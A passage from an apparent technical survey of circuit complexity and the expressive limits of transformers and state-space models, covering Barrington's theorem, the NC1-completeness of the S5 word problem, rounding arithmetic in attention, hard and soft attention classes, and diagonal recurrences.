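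- **NOT f.** Take a program for f with target σ⁻¹ and multiply both permutations in its last instruction by σ on the right. The product is now σ⁻¹σ, the identity, when f is 1, and σ when f is 0. The length stays the same.
- **f AND g.** Renaming the five objects in the table turns (13254) into σ and gives two other five-cycles in place of α and β. Run a program for f with the new α as target, one for g with the new β, one for f with α⁻¹ and one for g with β⁻¹.
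- **f OR g.** This is NOT (NOT f AND NOT g).

Combining two programs with an AND or OR gives a program at most four times as long as the longer one. A formula of depth d, not counting NOT gates, therefore becomes a product of at most 4ᵈ permutations. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ has depth 2, so the bound is 16, but ten permutations are enough because x₃ needs only one instruction each time it appears in the program. An NC1 formula has depth at most c · log₂ n for some constant c, so 4ᵈ is at most n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n.

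A program of this kind amounts to a machine that reads the input bits in a fixed order, possibly many times each, and stores only which of five states it is in. By Barrington's theorem, such a machine of polynomial length can decide whether most of its input bits are 1, because this problem, called majority, is in NC1. The theorem surprised complexity theorists, some of whom had conjectured that this was impossible because the machine has no room to store the count.

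Translating an input into a sequence of permutations takes almost no computation. Each permutation depends on a single input bit, so every bit of its encoding is constant, a copy of that input bit, or the negation of that input bit. If constant-depth circuits could solve the word problem of S5, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1. The word problem of S5 is itself in NC1, so it is NC1-complete.

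### All non-solvable monoids are equally hard

The construction uses only even permutations, so it already works in A5. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses A5 for this reason to build a task it calls "inherently sequential".

The argument needs a small change for other non-solvable groups. Repeatedly taking commutator subgroups of such a group ends at a subgroup H, larger than the identity, that is generated by its own commutators. Every element of H is then a product of at most k commutators, where k is a constant. Each AND lengthens the program by a factor of at most 4k instead of 4, so its length is at most (4k)ᵈ, which is still polynomial in n. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes, the word problem of every fixed non-solvable group is NC1-complete, even when each input symbol may depend on only one bit.

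The same construction fails in a solvable group. The commutator of two reflections in S3 is a rotation, so S3 can compute the AND of two bits. But if f and g are both ANDs, their programs have rotations as targets, and the commutator of two rotations is the identity. The AND can still be extended one bit at a time, because the commutator of a rotation and a reflection is another rotation. Each new bit more than doubles the program's length, and the AND of n bits takes 3 · 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 permutations. For 20 bits, this is 1,572,862 permutations in S3, whereas a balanced formula of depth 5 needs at most 1,024 in A5.

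Knowing the input length in advance helps with (aa)*, but it cannot make a regular language easy if its syntactic monoid contains a non-solvable group G. Let s be the length that defines the stable semigroup, and let N be the subgroup of elements of G produced by words whose length is divisible by s. The quotient G/N is cyclic, because an element's coset depends only on the length, modulo s, of the words that produce it. If N were solvable, G would be solvable too, so N is non-solvable.

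Words of length s produce every element of N, so one can replace each permutation in Barrington's construction with a word of that length. A circuit for the language can then distinguish the target from the identity when suitable words are added before and after the sequence. Therefore, every regular language with a non-solvable syntactic monoid is NC1-complete, and every other regular language is in ACC0.

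If TC0 differs from NC1, the regular languages in TC0 are exactly those with solvable syntactic monoids. ACC0 already contains all of these, so threshold gates would add no regular languages.

### What is proved and what is conditional

The lower bound for parity needs no assumptions, but the one for S5 does, because completeness only shows that S5's word problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NC1.

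| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Parity is not in AC0 | Proved in the early 1980s |
| The word problem of S3 is in ACC0 | Proved |
| Gates modulo a single prime are not enough for S3 in constant depth and polynomial size | Proved in 1987 |
| The word problem of S5 is NC1-complete | Proved in 1989 |
| The word problem of S5 is not in AC0 | Proved, since S5 contains C2 |
| The word problem of S5 is not in ACC0 | True exactly if ACC0 ≠ NC1 |
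| The word problem of S5 is not in TC0 | True exactly if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The usual conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 implies only that any family of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits fails on S5 or A5 at infinitely many input lengths. Such a family could still succeed at infinitely many others, so *Ceiling of a Task* explicitly assumes that it fails at every sufficiently large length.

Under this assumption, it also derives that random sequences of A5 elements are hard, and not only specially constructed ones. Groups make this possible because one can disguise any sequence g₁, g₂, …, gₙ as a random one. Pick random elements h₁, …, hₙ and replace the sequence with

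g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, h₂⁻¹g₃h₃, …, hₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙhₙ.

Each new element is uniformly random and independent of the others. The new product is g₁g₂…gₙhₙ, so multiplying it on the right by hₙ⁻¹ recovers the original product. A circuit that was right on, for example, 60% of random sequences could therefore solve every sequence by a vote over many copies randomized this way. This makes random test data for state tracking a fair sample of the hard cases.

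### One regular language as a witness

Every problem in NC1 reduces to the word problem of S5, so if any problem in NC1 lies outside TC0, the word problem of S5 does too. The same holds for ACC0.

An automaton with five states and two input letters can recognize an NC1-complete language. Suppose five cups stand in a row and there are two moves. One shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last going to the front, and the other swaps the cups in the first two places. These moves generate all of S5. The language of move sequences that return the first cup to its starting place has a five-state minimal automaton, and its syntactic monoid is S5, so the language is NC1-complete. ACC0 contains every language whose automaton has four states or fewer, so a regular language outside ACC0 or TC0 would need at least five.

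S5 is also a useful witness because its long products split into short ones. Suppose constant-depth threshold circuits with n³ wires could multiply n permutations. Multiplying a million permutations directly would take 10¹⁸ wires. Multiplying them in blocks of ten, then multiplying the results in blocks of ten, and so on for six rounds, would take 111,111 blocks of 1,000 wires each, or about 10⁸ wires in total, at six times the depth. In general, if S5 is in TC0, then for every ε > 0 it has constant-depth threshold circuits with about n^(1+ε) wires.

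S5 would therefore lie outside TC0 if, for some fixed ε > 0, no threshold circuits of constant depth could solve its word problem with at most n^(1+ε) wires. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký pointed out this kind of argument in 2010. Known lower bounds come close. Parity needs more than linearly many wires in threshold circuits of any constant depth d, but the exponent in the known bound exceeds 1 only by an amount that shrinks like 1/2.41ᵈ. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that proving such a bound for an NC1-complete problem, with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41, would separate TC0 from NC1.

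### The status of the question in December 2026

Whether TC0 equals NC1 and whether ACC0 equals NC1 both appear to be open as of 5 December 2026, although AI systems settled many other problems in complexity theory that autumn. OpenAI alone released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists among them a proof of the unique games conjecture and a result on randomness in computations with logarithmic memory, and notes that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

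Lower bounds followed in late November, but for algebraic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. OpenAI then proved that multiplying two n × n matrices with algebraic circuits takes about n^2.25 operations. There was still no such proof for Boolean circuits, according to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

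One of the new results, in OpenAI's matrix paper, comes closer to Boolean circuits. It is a lower bound, slightly more than linear, for testing whether all the items in a list are different. The proof-checking site Go Check Yourself worked out how to transfer it to Boolean circuits with two-input gates in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). But a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can solve this problem by comparing every pair of items, so the problem is in AC0 and no lower bound on it can separate the larger classes.

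The methods that worked against AC0 and against gates modulo a prime face a known obstacle for TC0. Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that such methods would also distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later constructed functions in TC0 that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom, so a separation probably needs a different kind of method. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) calls a superpolynomial lower bound "a major open problem" even for threshold circuits with two layers.

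Ryan Williams found a method that avoids this obstacle for ACC0. It turns slightly faster algorithms for analysing circuits into lower bounds. In 2011 he used it to prove that some problems in nondeterministic exponential time are not in ACC0. Those problems are far harder than anything in NC1, so his result does not rule out that ACC0 and NC1 are equal.

Experts disagree about how soon proofs about Boolean circuits might arrive. After the November results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) that he expects no such proof in his lifetime and sees no good approaches. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle whether TC0 equals NC1, since both classes lie inside P, but its methods might well help settle that question.

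Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, and the limits on transformers that involve S5 depend on that assumption. Similar expectations have been wrong before. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that matrix multiplication takes only about n² operations, but the November proof refuted this for arithmetic circuits.

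## Upper bounds on transformers from counter-freeness

If a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, counter-freeness limits what it can compute, whether or not TC0 differs from NC1. The long sums in its attention layers then behave like counter-free automata, so AC0 circuits can simulate the whole network, which therefore cannot compute parity on long inputs. Later work narrowed the bound from AC0 to the star-free languages and, under some kinds of arithmetic, to the languages with R-trivial monoids.

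### Rounded sums as automata

For each position, an attention head computes a relevance score for every readable position. It turns each score into a positive weight, multiplies the weight by a value stored at that position, adds up the products and divides by the total weight. Most of these steps combine only a few numbers, but the sum of the products and the sum of the weights each have one term for each position. Li and colleagues therefore had to show that AC0 circuits can add n numbers the way a computer does.

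A computer adds the first two numbers, rounds the result, adds the third number, rounds again, and so on. The running total is always one of the finitely many numbers in the format, and the next total depends only on the current total and the next term. The sum is thus an automaton whose states and input symbols are both numbers in the format. It has no counter, for three reasons:

1. Adding the same number y to two totals preserves their order. If q ≤ r, then q + y ≤ r + y.
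2. Rounding to the nearest number in the format also preserves order. The map f that sends q to the rounded value of q + y is therefore order-preserving, and so is any composition of such maps. Every sequence of terms thus induces an order-preserving map on the totals.
3. An order-preserving map f on a finite ordered set has no cycle of two or more elements. If q ≤ f(q), then applying f to both sides gives f(q) ≤ f(f(q)), and so on. The sequence q, f(q), f(f(q)), … never falls, so it cannot return to a value it has left, and it must eventually stop changing. If f(q) ≤ q, the sequence never rises, and the same argument applies.

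The automaton is counter-free, and AC0 circuits can simulate every counter-free automaton.

In a format with two significant bits, every number is an integer from −3 to 3 times a power of two. The non-negative integers it can represent are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and so on. If we start at 0 and repeatedly add 1, the total reaches 4, and the next exact result, 5, is halfway between 4 and 6. Li and colleagues break ties in favour of the smaller absolute value, so 5 rounds to 4 and the total stays there. The table compares this with a two-bit integer that wraps around to 0 after 3.

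| Ones added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total with wrap-around | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Wrap-around addition does not preserve order. The total 2 is less than 3, but adding 1 turns them into 3 and 0. Repeatedly adding 1 cycles through all four totals, so the transition monoid is C4. An attention layer that used this arithmetic could compute parity from the last bit of a sum.

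With rounding, a head can count only up to a threshold. Suppose every position has weight 1 and stores its symbol, 0 or 1, as its value. If the input has at least four symbols and k of them are ones, the weighted sum is the smaller of k and 4, and the total weight is 4. So the head outputs the same number for four ones among a thousand symbols as for a thousand ones.

The argument works because attention only adds to the running total. Some recurrent networks can multiply the total by −1, which reverses the order and swaps 1 with −1, so this multiplication is a counter.

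### The precision the theorem requires

The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and floating-point numbers whose significant digits and exponent each take a constant number of bits. The number of values stored at each position may grow polynomially with the input length n. Sums that exceed the format's largest number, B, stay at B instead of becoming infinite. The transformer may use arbitrary position encodings (numbers that represent each symbol's place in the input), and the network may differ for each n. Under these conditions the bound is exact, because Li and colleagues also prove that such transformers can solve every problem in AC0.

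The number of bits must be constant because the circuit's depth depends on the number of states in the automaton. With about log n bits, the number of possible totals grows with n, so the depth would grow too. For this case Li and colleagues prove a TC0 bound, but only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. Earlier proofs of the TC0 bound assumed that the computer adds all the terms exactly and rounds once at the end.

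Fixed-point addition is exact unless the total would leave the range from −B to B, in which case the total stops at the nearer bound. An example is B = 3 with the terms 3, 2, −4, −4, 2, ignoring for simplicity that −4 is out of range.

| Term | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 3 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Total kept between −3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Between the second and fourth terms the exact total falls by 8, more than the permitted range's width of 6, so the restricted total must be at the bottom, −3, after the fourth term. It never hits a boundary after that, so the final answer is −3 + 2 = −1. Threshold circuits can compute all the exact totals at once, find the last fall or rise of at least 2B, and work out the answer from the point where that change ends. Li and colleagues left open whether the TC0 bound also holds when the numbers have exponents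 and each addition is followed by rounding.

The order of the additions matters as well, because rounded addition is not associative. In the two-bit format, (4 + 1) + 1 gives 4, whereas 4 + (1 + 1) gives 6. The proof assumes that the computer adds the terms one after another, but processors often add blocks of terms first and then add the block totals. The result stays in AC0 if the number of such levels is fixed, because the theorem covers the sums at each level.

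A balanced tree of additions has about log₂ n levels, and Li and colleagues leave this case to future work. The bound on the sum does not survive there. Represent "false" by 0 and "true" by B. If totals stay between −B and B, then x + y computes the OR of two such values, and

((x + (y − B)) − B) + B

computes their AND. A tree of additions can therefore evaluate any formula made of ANDs and ORs over the input bits and their negations. Parity has such formulas of logarithmic depth, so a tree with polynomially many terms can compute it.

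The number format determines how soon the limit matters in practice. Li and colleagues use the example of Llama 2, a language model from Meta that accepts up to 4,096 tokens and uses the 16-bit format BF16. BF16 has no number between 256 and 258, so a running total of ones stops at 256. In float16, which is more precise, it stops at 2,048. Float16 can store the tiny weights needed to average over many millions of tokens, but it cannot add that many equal weights one at a time. With 32-bit numbers, which implementations often use for the totals, the limit is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

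### How a chain of thought lifts the bound

A language model can write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a result that took all the layers to compute is available at the first layer. The number of sequential steps then depends on both the number of layers and the number of tokens written.

Li and colleagues prove that chain of thought removes the AC0 limit. For any polynomial T(n), a transformer with constant depth, constant precision and about log n stored values per position can use T(n) steps of chain of thought to solve any problem that has Boolean circuits of any depth with T(n) gates. With polynomially many steps, these transformers solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits.

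In the construction, each token of the chain is the value of one gate. At each step, the position encoding specifies the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. For the circuit x₂ AND (NOT x₁) with input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the transformer first writes 1, the value of NOT x₁, and then 1, the value of the AND gate.

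A circuit can run a finite automaton on n symbols with a number of gates proportional to n, so a linear number of chain-of-thought steps is enough for a transformer to recognize any regular language, including parity and the word problem of S5. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer without a chain of thought cannot solve the word problem of S5, even with about log n bits per fixed-point number and polynomially many stored values per position.

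A transformer that writes a chain of thought of only logarithmic length is still in AC0. If the chain has c · log₂ n bits, there are nᶜ possible chains. A circuit can test all of them in parallel, select the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written, and read off its answer. This adds only a constant number of layers.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction about S5 by training transformers to multiply random permutations of five objects. One group learned from the final product alone. A second group also had to predict the partial products at earlier positions but could not read them back, which controlled for the extra information in the training data. A third group produced the partial products as a chain of thought. Only the third group solved the task well, even though its scoring required every token of the chain to be correct. The other two groups were mostly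 about 20% accurate, no better than guessing one of five objects.

On addition modulo 7, by contrast, shallow transformers in the second group did well at moderate lengths. This is consistent with the AC0 bound, which applies only to sufficiently long inputs. The models used float16, which has enough bits to count accurately over sequences this short.

### Hard attention and the star-free languages

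Another way to make attention easier to analyse is to remove the sums. With unique hard attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) showed that such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when they have no position encodings and a head can be restricted to positions strictly before its own.

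The result needs no assumption about precision. A head copies one vector instead of averaging many, so only finitely many vectors can occur, however long the input is. If there are N possible vectors before a layer, there are at most N(N + 1) after it, since the new vector depends only on the position's own vector and on the one the head read, if any. For a two-letter alphabet, there are at most 2 vectors before the first layer, 6 after it and 42 after the second.

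Yang and colleagues prove the equivalence through a small programming language, B-RASP, in which each step of a program computes a truth value for every position. Its central operation finds the rightmost earlier position j at which a condition S holds and returns the value of another condition V at j. If no such position exists, it returns a default value D. One hard-attention head can carry out this operation.

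A flip-flop is a single operation of this kind. S holds where the input is a write, V holds where the write sets the state to 1, and D is the start state. A cascade of flip-flops therefore becomes a program with one such operation for each flip-flop, and by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem these programs recognize every star-free language. The program for the (ab)* cascade, with its record of the last letter and its error flag, computes these values on abba:

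| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | b | a |
| Previous letter was a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error at this position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error at an earlier position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program accepts a nonempty word if its last letter is b and the last two rows are 0 at the final position, so it rejects abba.

For the other direction, Yang and colleagues translate each operation into temporal logic. The result at a position is true if S and V held together at some earlier position and S has not held since, or if S has never held before and D is true. The translation requires S to depend only on the position being read, not on the reading position. Any program can meet this requirement by using a separate copy of the operation for each combination of facts about the reading position, but this can make the program exponentially longer.

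Small changes to the model change the class of languages it recognizes. If every attention mask lets a position attend to itself, as in standard transformers, hard-attention transformers recognize exactly those star-free languages in which repeating a letter in place never changes whether a word belongs to the language. They can check that a word consists of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a and ending with b, but they cannot recognize (ab)* because they cannot distinguish ab from aab.

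For every k, some star-free language needs a transformer with k + 1 layers when the attention heads read only earlier positions and break ties to the right. One example is the language of words over {a, b, c} that contain k + 1 a's in a row once all the c's are deleted. So no fixed number of layers is enough for all star-free languages, although each needs only finitely many.

Position encodings enlarge the class of languages that transformers can recognize. The original transformer used sine and cosine waves of the position. If their frequencies are rational, the waves repeat and take only finitely many values, and Yang and colleagues show that the transformers then recognize exactly the regular languages in AC0. For (aa)*, a wave that alternates between −1 and 1 indicates at the last position whether the length is even. Such waves provide the same information as the tests x ≡ 0 (mod q)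 in the logical description of this class. The original frequencies were not rational, so the result applies to a simplified version of the original design.

Other encodings with finitely many values can let the transformer recognize non-regular languages. For example, if the encoding marks the middle of the input, the transformer can recognize words made of m a's followed by m b's, with separators around and between them. The transformer still recognizes only languages in AC0, because the circuit for each input length can include the encoding's values as constants.

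Hard attention cannot determine whether most symbols in a binary input are 1, a task called majority. This is a clear weakness in a model of real transformers, which average over many positions. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers learn majority and solve it on inputs longer than those in training. The star-free theory thus correctly predicts that transformers struggle with parity, but wrongly predicts that they struggle with majority.

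### Soft attention with fixed precision

Real transformers use soft attention, in which every readable position can receive some weight. Li and Cotterell (2025) analysed soft attention in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, for transformers with fixed precision, no position encodings and heads that read only earlier positions. These transformers recognize exactly the languages with an R-trivial syntactic monoid, those whose minimal automaton never returns to a state it has left. This class is much smaller than the star-free languages and excludes (ab)*, whose automaton moves back and forth between two states.

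In Li and Cotterell's model, the upper bound follows from how the attention weights shrink. The head divides each weight by the total before computing the weighted sum. If many positions share the attention, each share is too small for the number format and rounds to zero, so the sum has a bounded number of nonzero terms. Its value depends on how many earlier positions carry each possible value, counted up to a threshold, and these capped counts never fall as the input gets longer.

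Nothing in the capped counts shows which of two symbols came last. Li and Cotterell use a known test for R-trivial monoids: there must be some K such that

(st)ᴷs = (st)ᴷ

for all elements s and t. The flip-flop fails the test. If s is "set to a" and t is "set to b", the left side leaves the cell in state a and the right side leaves it in state b. These transformers can tell whether a word begins with b, but not whether it ends with b.

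The vanishing shares also complicate the lower bound. Li and Cotterell use a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position", and show that a transformer can evaluate each of its formulas. A head can detect whether any earlier position has a property by spreading its attention over all earlier positions that have it. But if there are too many of them, all the shares vanish and the head gives the same output as if there were none.

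A second layer corrects the error. It attends only to positions that have the property and at which the first layer reported an earlier one. There are never too many of these, because the first layer stops reporting once the limit is exceeded. In this example, at most two positions can share the attention:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
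| First layer's report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the property and a report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer's report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer reports | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is correct at every position.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of this type on twelve languages, with 15 runs per language, using words of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on words of 41 to 500 symbols. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages with R-trivial monoids, but no run did on any of the other seven. Among those seven, the best runs reached 87.7% on (ab)*, 64.8% on words that end with a given letter and 52.1% on parity. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, reached 100% on all twelve languages, so the training data were sufficient to learn the tasks.

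The results match the predicted boundary exactly, but they do not confirm the mechanism in the proof. The models used 32-bit numbers, and the longest test words were short enough for a head to spread its attention over every position without any share rounding to zero, so something other than the number of bits must have prevented the models from learning the remaining languages.

### When the order of summation decides the class

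The R-trivial bound depends on how the computer carries out the sums. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) models this arithmetic more closely. In this model, a head reads the input from left to right and keeps two running totals for each possible query, one for the weighted values and one for the weights. It rounds after every addition and divides only at the end. Widely used implementations such as FlashAttention also compute attention in a single pass over the input.

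With a fixed number of bits, the totals have finitely many possible values, so each head is a finite automaton. Heads in the same layer run side by side, and successive layers form a cascade. Nowak and colleagues use four classes of automata that are preserved when layers are stacked in the stated order, so the type of attention in the heads limits the whole transformer:

| Attention | What it can remember | Class of languages | Example |
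|---|---|---|---|
| Each head reads only the previous position | the last few symbols | definite | words that end with b |
| "Sharp" soft attention | which events have occurred, as on a checklist | R-trivial | words that begin with b |
| The first type in lower layers, the second in higher layers | a checklist of short patterns | locally R-trivial | (ab)* |
| Ordinary soft attention | also the most recent write | star-free | the flip-flop |

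A language is definite if, for some fixed k, the last k symbols of a word determine whether the word belongs to it. For (ab)*, the window of the last k symbols gives the previous letter, and the checklist records whether an error has occurred.

These classes correspond to restricted memory cells. In 1973 Stiffler refined the Krohn–Rhodes theorem by showing that definite automata are cascades of flip-flops without "keep", so every input overwrites the cell. Stiffler also showed that R-trivial automata are cascades of flip-flops with only one of the two "set" inputs, so a cell can be turned on but never off.

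Unlike ordinary soft attention, sharp attention completely ignores a position whose weight is too small to change the total weight. The total weight never falls, and a sharp attention head's state can change only if some total weight rises. The head therefore never returns to a state it has left, which makes its monoid R-trivial.

Ordinary soft attention can still change the sum of the weighted values after the total weight has stopped growing. Nowak and colleagues use this to build a flip-flop. In the two-bit format, suppose that each position has weight 1 and that the total weight has stopped at 4. The sum of the weighted values is 0 or 1 and stores the state. Adding 16 to either value gives 16, because 17 rounds to 16. Adding −16 then gives 0, which erases the old state, and adding 1 sets the new state to 1. In exact arithmetic, adding 16 and then −16 would leave the old state unchanged,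 so the flip-flop relies on rounding error to erase it.

Ordinary soft attention still cannot count. When a head reads the same word repeatedly, the total weights eventually stop growing, and the other totals change by order-preserving maps, as in the argument of Li and colleagues. Each head is therefore aperiodic. Any cascade of these heads is also aperiodic, so the transformer recognizes only star-free languages.

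Nowak and colleagues also state that all four bounds are tight if the maps between layers can be arbitrary functions on finite sets. For the star-free class, this claim is weaker than the upper bound. Their flip-flop needs two or three additions per write, but a head makes only one addition per symbol, and the flip-flops in a cascade must be able to switch at every symbol. The tightness proof relies on the assumption about maps between layers to bridge this gap.

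Reversing the order of summation changes the second and third classes. Suppose every position has weight 1 in the two-bit format. With sharp attention, the total weight reaches 4 after four positions, and the head ignores the rest. Its output therefore depends on the first four symbols of the input if it adds from left to right, and on the most recent four if it adds from right to left. With right-to-left summation, the L-trivial class replaces its mirror image, the R-trivial class. The L-trivial class contains the language of words that end with b but not the language of words that begin with b.

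### Why the bounds differ

The four bounds are all correct because they concern different idealized machines.

| Source | Attention | Arithmetic | Position encodings | Languages recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | soft | constant number of bits, rounding after each addition | arbitrary | all of AC0 |
| Yang and colleagues | hard | exact | none | star-free |
| Yang and colleagues | hard | exact | periodic waves | regular languages in AC0 |
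| Li and Cotterell | soft | constant number of bits, order of terms irrelevant | none | R-trivial |
| Nowak and colleagues | soft | constant number of bits, rounding from left to right | none | at most star-free |

The flip-flop separates Li and Cotterell's model from the others. A hard-attention head can read the last write directly, and a left-to-right sum can use rounding to erase earlier terms. In Li and Cotterell's model, the sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so neither method works. Their R-trivial bound matches the one Nowak and colleagues prove for sharp attention, which also rules out erasing by rounding.

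The models with position encodings can recognize (aa)*, but those without can't because they recognize only star-free languages. Nowak and colleagues leave out position encodings because these encodings give the same letter different effects at different positions, so a word no longer corresponds to a single element of a monoid. Li and colleagues can allow position encodings because they bound the circuit for each input length separately.

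## Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent neural network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, as an automaton does. Traditional recurrent networks can simulate any finite automaton, but training them is slow because their steps must run one after another. State-space models, a newer family that includes Mamba, restrict the update so that a computer can run many steps in parallel. This restriction also limits which parts of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade a layer can implement.

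### Linear recurrences

The state of a state-space layer is a list h of d numbers. At step t the layer computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where Aₜ is a d × d matrix and bₜ is a list of d numbers. In Mamba, both depend on the current input. Applying (A₁, b₁) and then (A₂, b₂) gives

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a matrix times h plus a constant list. The description of the combined step is no longer than that of a single step. A computer can therefore compose the steps in pairs, as in the tree that puts every regular language in NC1, and obtain all n states in a number of rounds proportional to log n. An update such as hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + vₜ) has no such shortcut, because a composition of many tanh functions does not simplify to a short formula.

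Composing full matrices takes a lot of computation, so many state-space models use diagonal matrices, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero. Each of the d numbers in the state then evolves separately by the rule h → ah + b, and composing two steps takes only a few operations per number.

### What one multiplier can do

For a single number, the multiplier a decides which kind of component the layer can implement.

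| Multiplier a | Added term b | Effect on h | Role in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | replaces h with r | "set to r" |
| 1 | 0 | leaves h unchanged | "keep" |
| −1 | 0 | reverses the sign of h | toggle (C2) |
| between 0 and 1 | any | moves h towards b/(1 − a) | fading memory |
| 1 | not 0 | adds b at every step | unbounded tally |
| a complex number that rotates by 1/k of a full turn | 0 | rotates h in the complex plane | counter modulo k |

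A layer that multiplies its state by 0 or 1, depending on the input, is a flip-flop, and one that multiplies by 1 or −1 computes parity. The parity layer starts with h = 1 and multiplies h by −1 when it reads a 1 and by 1 when it reads a 0. On the input 1011, h takes the values −1, −1, 1 and −1. The final value is negative because the number of ones is odd.

Multipliers strictly between 0 and 1 cannot do either job for long. If two copies of a layer start with different values and read the same input, each step multiplies the difference between them by the multiplier a. With a = 1/2, twenty steps shrink the difference to less than a millionth of its original size, and rounding soon removes it.

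Mamba computes its multipliers as exponentials of numbers that are zero or negative, so they can equal 1 or come as close to 0 as necessary, but they are never negative or greater than 1.

### From TC0 to the star-free languages

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, trace how the known limits on these models became sharper. In 2024 William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved that two common designs stay within TC0: models with real diagonal matrices that depend on the input, and models that use the same matrix at every step. For a single number, writing out the recurrence shows why:

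hₙ = bₙ + aₙbₙ₋₁ + aₙaₙ₋₁bₙ₋₂ + … + aₙ⋯a₁h₀.

Constant-depth threshold circuits can add and multiply n numbers, so they can evaluate this sum without going through the intermediate states. If TC0 differs from NC1, these models cannot solve the word problem of S5, even though they carry a state from symbol to symbol.

The argument does not cover matrices that are neither diagonal nor fixed. If Aₜ can be any permutation matrix, a single layer whose state h has five entries can track the shell game with five cups. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proposed a version of the early state-space model S4 with input-dependent matrices, and it did better on non-solvable tasks like this one.

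The TC0 bound is loose for existing diagonal models. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that, among regular languages, models with nonnegative diagonal matrices recognize exactly the star-free ones. The result holds when numbers can have any number of digits before the binary point but only a fixed number after it.

One direction uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. Each flip-flop of a cascade becomes a number that a layer overwrites or keeps, and later layers read the results of earlier ones. For example, Sarrof and colleagues build a single two-layer model for strings of any length in which the instructions "write", "read" and "ignore" alternate with bits. The bit after each "read" must equal the bit after the most recent "write". The first layer overwrites its state at every instruction and keeps it at every bit, so at a bit it still holds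 the preceding instruction. The second layer overwrites its state with the current bit if that instruction was "write", and otherwise keeps it.

For the other direction, suppose the input is all ones. Each step in the first layer then multiplies each number by a fixed a ≥ 0 and adds a fixed b, so the number may settle down, grow or fall, but it never alternates. Sarrof and colleagues show that, after normalization, the layer's outputs converge as the input gets longer. The next layer then receives nearly constant inputs, so its outputs converge too. After enough ones, the model's output no longer shows whether the number of ones is even or odd. The argument works for any counter, because each reading of a repeated word also multiplies each number by a fixed nonnegative factor and adds a fixed amount.

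Sarrof and colleagues proved that a model whose multiplier is the same for every symbol, as in S4, cannot recognize parity even if the multiplier is negative, at least when any rotation it performs is a rational fraction of a full turn. A fixed multiplier of −1 flips the state at every step, which is enough to recognize (aa)*, but parity also needs a symbol that leaves the state unchanged. Every state-space model that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed had either fixed or nonnegative multipliers. They also proved that a model without either restriction could recognize all regular languages known to be in TC0, which are those with solvable syntactic monoids.

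### Negative and complex eigenvalues

For matrices that are not diagonal, eigenvalues play the role of the multipliers. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ such that Av = λv for some nonzero vector v, so A multiplies any vector in the direction of v by λ. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries.

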